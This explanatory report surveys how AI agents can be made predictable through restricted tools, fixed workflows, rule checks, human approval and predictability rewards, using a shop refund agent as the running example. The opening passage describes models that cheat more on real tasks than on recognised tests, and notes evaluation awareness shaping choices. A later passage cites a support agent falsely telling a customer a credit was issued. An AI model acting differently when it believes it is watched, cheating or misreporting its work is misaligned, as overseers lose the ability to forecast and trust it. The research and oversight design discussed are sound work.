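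Suppose those rates hold more widely, and that Fable 5.2 recognises 90% of tests but suspects a test in only 5% of real tasks. It would then cheat in about 10% of test runs ($0.9 \times 7\% + 0.1 \times 34\%$) and about 33% of real ones ($0.05 \times 7\% + 0.95 \times 34\%$). A forecast based on the tests would be too low by a factor of more than three.

A forecaster could correct for this if the factor stayed the same from one model to the next, but in peralice's experiment it changed. A correction based on Fable 5.1 would have been close to zero, which would have left a large error in the forecast for Fable 5.2. The newer, more capable model was harder to forecast from tests, even though it cheated less on the same task.

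It would help to know how much a model's behaviour changes across many tests when it recognises that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for not reporting this. Anthropic did publish a related figure. Using tools that read the model's internal state, it found signs in 43% of its audit conversations that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. As cheema notes, these percentages don't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Similar tools also did poorly in the CHIVE tests, which is a further reason for caution.

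## Narrowing the task to make an agent predictable

A team that can't reliably predict what an agent will do can limit what the agent is able to do. For example, a shop could allow a refund agent only a few actions and specify when it may take each one, instead of giving it a company login and asking it to sort out each complaint. Most teams with deployed agents seem to have chosen something closer to the restricted approach.

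### What teams deploy

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). Of 306 valid survey responses, 86 concerned agents in production or in a pilot, and 60 of those respondents reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes. Of these 60, 68% reported at most 10 steps, and 47% reported fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and only in a sandbox.

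Pan and colleagues call reliability the top challenge, but the survey evidence for this is weak. Only 29 respondents ranked five groups of difficulties, and 11 of them put "core technical performance" first. That group includes reliability, but also speed, scale and computing resources. The interviews are better evidence. In them, teams said they limited the agent's steps partly because its planning varied.

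A survey of deployed agents can't show whether narrow projects succeed more often, because it leaves out the projects that teams abandoned. Suppose 100 teams build fixed workflows, 25 build free agents, and a fifth of each group reach deployment. Then 20 of the 25 deployed agents have fixed workflows, which is the same 80% as in the interviews, even though both designs succeeded equally often.

Agents in the full set of responses, which includes prototypes, run for more steps than the deployed ones do. Pan and colleagues infer that teams tighten the limits before deployment. But they didn't follow projects over time, so another possible explanation is that long-running agents are more likely to fail before they are deployed.

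In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 builders of software-engineering agents and surveyed 80. They describe an effect they call "change nothing, change everything", in which a provider's model update changes how the agent plans and uses tools although the team has changed nothing. One of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed keeps old models running alongside new ones for this reason. Limits written in ordinary code still apply after such an update, but a record of the agent's past behaviour may be out of date.

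Human approval is rare in public workflow templates. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, analysed 6,003 templates from n8n, a platform for connecting language models to services such as email. In 41.8% of them, the model's output passes through some logic or parsing before it reaches an outside service, and in 26.5% it goes there directly. Only 2.8% contain an approval step. Templates are often tutorials, so companies may add approval later. Some templates only save a draft email, so a person still decides whether to send it, even without a formal approval step.

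In live use, people seem to be involved much more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that 73% of the tool calls Anthropic's models make for outside developers have a human in the loop in some way, and that 0.8% are irreversible. These estimates are rough because Claude classified the calls from limited context.

### A refund agent with free tool use

Suppose a customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken. The shop's agent can use a shell, the order database, the payment system and an email account. In one run, it looks up the order, reads the returns policy and refunds $40. In another, it searches old emails, finds that a colleague once sent a replacement and a voucher, and does the same. In a third, it issues the refund before checking whether the customer has already received one. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) lists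 this last fault, along with looping and skipping a required step, as typical of agents controlled only by a prompt.

The shop then limits the agent to five actions: look up an order, check the refund rules, issue a refund, write to the customer, and hand the case to an employee. The scaffold gives the model only these tools and returns an error for any other call.

An observer can now rule out every action that isn't on the list, including ones nobody has thought of. Predicting the exact trajectory is still hard, because ten steps with five options each allow almost 10 million sequences, even before counting different refund amounts and wording. The list most improves outcome-level prediction of side effects, since the agent can no longer delete the order database, for example.

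But the agent can no longer send a replacement, ask the courier what happened, or fix the faulty record that caused the complaint, so an employee has to do these things.

Teams restrict an agent's actions in several ways. Six teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues let their agents read data but not change it, and another put a layer of simplified commands between the agent and its live systems. A team can also merge several commands into one. In a retail case in *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), this cut the number of tool calls from 11 to 2, so the model made fewer decisions that could differ between runs.

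A closed list of tools doesn't limit what the agent writes. In one test in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a user asks a support agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, but no tool can issue credits. The agent fails if it tells the customer that the credit was issued. The shop could prevent false promises by allowing only prewritten messages, but then the agent couldn't answer unusual questions.

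### A fixed workflow with model calls inside it

With a closed list, the model still decides what to do next. In a fixed workflow, ordinary code decides, and calls the model only for particular jobs:

1. The model reads the customer's message and returns the order number and the reason for the complaint in a set format.
2. The code looks up the order.
3. The code checks whether the parcel arrived within the past 30 days and cost at most $100.
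4. If both are true, the code issues the refund. If not, it hands the case to an employee.
5. The model writes the reply.

This greatly improves action-level prediction. Someone who knows the delivery date and the price can predict every step except the wording of the reply, as long as the model reads the message correctly. The shop can test that reading step on thousands of old messages, which is much easier than testing whole trajectories. Qiu and colleagues give "check eligibility for a refund" as an instruction that a model may interpret in several ways, whereas a condition in code has only one meaning.

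The agent can no longer change the plan. If a customer complains about two orders in one message, or mentions that the kettle gave someone an electric shock, the workflow follows the same steps unless its designer foresaw the case. The workflow also repeats any mistake in its code. If it counts the 30 days from the order instead of the delivery, it will wrongly turn away every customer whose parcel arrived late enough to make the difference, although this error is easy to predict once somebody has found it.

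*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having a model write the workflow's code once, before any customer uses it. On 400 tasks that required choosing the right function and filling in its inputs, the code completed 96% without calling a model again. Reading 5,680 messy invoices still required model calls. The steps ran in the same order every time, but about a fifth of the details were wrong. The system got 80.0% of the key fields right, about the same as calling the model directly, and 80.4% of the line items, the best result of the methods compared.

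### Checks that block an action

A program can check an agent's proposed actions against written rules before they take effect. Suppose the agent proposes a $400 refund for a $40 kettle. The rules require that the order belong to the customer and that the total refunded not exceed the price paid. The proposal breaks the second rule, so the program rejects it and returns the reason, and the agent can try something else. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) includes such checks in its simulated customer-support system, where a rejected action leaves the business data unchanged.

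Checks make some outcomes predictable without making the agent's choices easier to predict. If a check blocks any refund larger than what the customer paid, the shop knows that no customer will be refunded more than that, even if nobody can predict what the agent will propose. This holds however capable the model is, provided the agent can't pay by another route or change the records the check relies on.

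The agent can no longer make justified exceptions, such as refunding return postage as well. A check is also limited by its data. No program can tell from the order record whether the kettle arrived broken. Tang and colleagues make the same point about a template that reads invoices, which catches duplicates and badly formatted answers but doesn't fully check that the amount the model extracted matches the original document.

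### Human approval at set points

In the last design, the agent does the preparation and then stops before an important step. Suppose the shop wants approval for refunds above $50. The agent looks up the order, drafts the refund and the reply, and waits. An employee approves or rejects the refund, and if nobody responds in time, the case goes to a manager.

The agent's actions are no easier to predict, but a person sees the important action before the agent takes it. Whether the outcome becomes easier to predict depends on how well employees review that action. The agent can no longer settle these cases at night or during a busy sale, when nobody is free to review them.

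How much review a team needs depends on how well it can predict where the agent fails. Suppose two agents each handle 70 of 100 requests correctly, the shop wants 90 correct, and reviewers fix every mistake they see. If one agent's 30 failures could be anywhere, employees must review about 67 requests to fix 20 of them. If the other agent's failures all fall among 40 requests that the shop can identify, such as those involving gift cards, employees need to review only about 27. *READY or Not* (2026) measures agents together with their reviewers, and found that systems with similar success rates on their own can need substantially different amounts of oversight to reach the same reliability.

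*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* argues that people can't approve every action as agents' work gets longer. It recommends requiring approval for actions that are risky, sensitive or hard to reverse, and relaxing the requirement for agents that have proved reliable. Anthropic's data suggest that people already approve less as tasks get more complex. Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

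New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who have used it about 750 times do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the agent instead of approving its actions beforehand, which works only if they notice a problem before the agent has done something irreversible.

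### Fixed workflows and free agents compared

The largest measured gain comes from *StructureClaw* (2026), which tested nine models on 50 structural-engineering scenarios, three times each. The share of runs that succeeded rose from 22.0% with general instructions only to 82.9% with a full workflow that chose the right procedure, guided the model and checked its files. The share of scenarios that a model solved in all three runs rose from 14.0% to 67.3%.

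That doesn't mean results varied less from run to run. The published figures imply that models had mixed results on 12% to 24% of scenarios without the workflow, and on 23% to 33% with it. As on the Princeton team's benchmarks, the weaker system, here the models without the workflow, was consistent largely because it kept failing. The two modes also differed in other ways, including which files the agent was expected to produce, so the gain can't be attributed to the fixed order of steps alone.

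Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IVR*, ran a test much closer to the refund agent. They simulated 703 customer-support conversations about online shopping, loans and telecoms. One agent received the whole procedure and all the tools in a single prompt. The other saw only the instructions and tools for the current step, and code chose the next step from the result. A conversation scored zero unless the agent made exactly the expected tool calls in the expected order. The score therefore also measures how well someone who knows the procedure could predict those calls. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.564 to 0.717, with most of the gain in conversations where something went wrong:

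| Conversation (GPT-4o) | Whole procedure in one prompt | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer leaves out information | 0.309 | 0.530 |

When given one step at a time, the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.649, better than GPT-4o did with the single prompt. Balaji and colleagues work for a company that sells this kind of system. The models date from 2024, and current ones probably handle a failed tool better without help, so the gap may have shrunk.

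Qiu and colleagues tested a fixed workflow on travel planning, where a plan must satisfy a budget and other constraints. The workflow produced acceptable plans for 35.6% of requests, compared with 18.0% for a system of cooperating agents built on the same model. The workflow broke constraints 11 times, and the cooperating agents broke them 275 times. Its runs took 10.2 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The workflow therefore took a similar number of steps each time and met most of the constraints, but almost two-thirds of its plans still failed.

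Structure sometimes makes little difference. In *Automating Data-Driven Modeling and Analysis for Engineering Applications* (2025), a team of agents under a supervisor and a single unconstrained agent each finished all ten trials. The team had seven error-free trials and the single agent had six, a difference that could easily be chance, though the team used 68% fewer tokens. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) narrowed the task with more specific instructions instead of code. Accuracy improved on most of the 12 tasks but stayed flat on five.

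Narrowing the task can also make results worse. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) tested the same Qwen model on reproducing published analyses, both in a fixed workflow of prompts and inside free agents. The free agents consistently succeeded more often. This makes sense because how to repair a broken analysis depends on which error appears, and nobody can write down all the steps beforehand. For refunds, by contrast, a shop already has a procedure that its employees follow. The agents' greater consistency on τ-bench than on GAIA fits this pattern.

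None of these designs removes the variation inside the remaining model calls, which takes deterministic inference.

### Agents that choose to be predictable

Instead of removing options, a designer can leave them all open and reward the agent for choosing ones that an observer expects. Lepers, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors*, work this out for a robot in a maze, using a Markov decision process. The observer knows the maze and the goal, and assumes that the robot takes a shortest route. In each position the observer guesses the next move, choosing at random if several moves are equally good. The robot knows this and receives the reward

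$$R(s,a) = \mathrm{pred}(a \mid s) - 1$$

where $\mathrm{pred}(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the observer guesses action $a$ in state $s$. A move that the observer is sure to guess earns 0, one of two equally good moves earns −0.5, and a move the observer doesn't expect at all earns −1. The total is minus the expected number of wrong guesses, so the robot that maximizes it is as easy to predict as possible.

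A robot's path diagonally across an open room is hard to predict. If the exit is four squares across and four squares up, there are 70 shortest routes, and at most points the observer has to guess which of two good moves the robot will make. In a corridor there is only one good move. In one maze the robot therefore takes a 17-step route through a corridor instead of a 15-step route through a room. The turn into the corridor surprises the observer, but the expected number of wrong guesses still falls from 2.9 to 1.5.

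Lepers and colleagues compared this robot with two that always took a shortest route, in seven mazes, and had people guess the moves. These are the totals over all the mazes, with the human results averaged over 19 participants:

| Robot | Steps | Wrong guesses expected | Wrong guesses by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random between equally good moves | 189 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| Has a fixed order of preference between them | 189 | 24.0 | 16.4 |
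| Chooses predictable moves | 192 | 13.8 | 9.7 |

The predictable robot took three extra steps over seven mazes, which lowered its score by only 0.12 points. In the original task, each move loses 0.04 points and reaching a goal earns 1. People made about a third as many mistakes predicting this robot as they did predicting the random one. Much of its advantage over the robot with fixed preferences came from the largest maze. On three of the five simplest mazes, people predicted the fixed-preference robot better because they quickly learned its habits. A consistent habit can therefore help an observer as much as planning to be predictable, and it requires no extra steps.

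The refund agent could use the same idea by always looking up the order before checking the refund rules, if the sequence makes no difference. A full version of the method would be much harder to build because it requires a complete model of the task and of what the observer expects. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2023) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning gives agents no incentive to be predictable and often pushes them to act more randomly so that they explore.

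Rewarding only predictability can also stop an agent from doing its job. Lepers and colleagues give an example in which the observer predicts the robot's next position instead of its next move. One action always leaves the robot where it is, and another reaches the goal 10% of the time and otherwise leaves it in place. The observer's best guess is always that the robot will stay, which is wrong only when the robot reaches the goal, so the most predictable policy is never to try. Adding a penalty for every step solves this, because a robot that stands still forever keeps accumulating penalties. Without a similar penalty, a refund agent that learned only to be predictable could hand every case to an employee.
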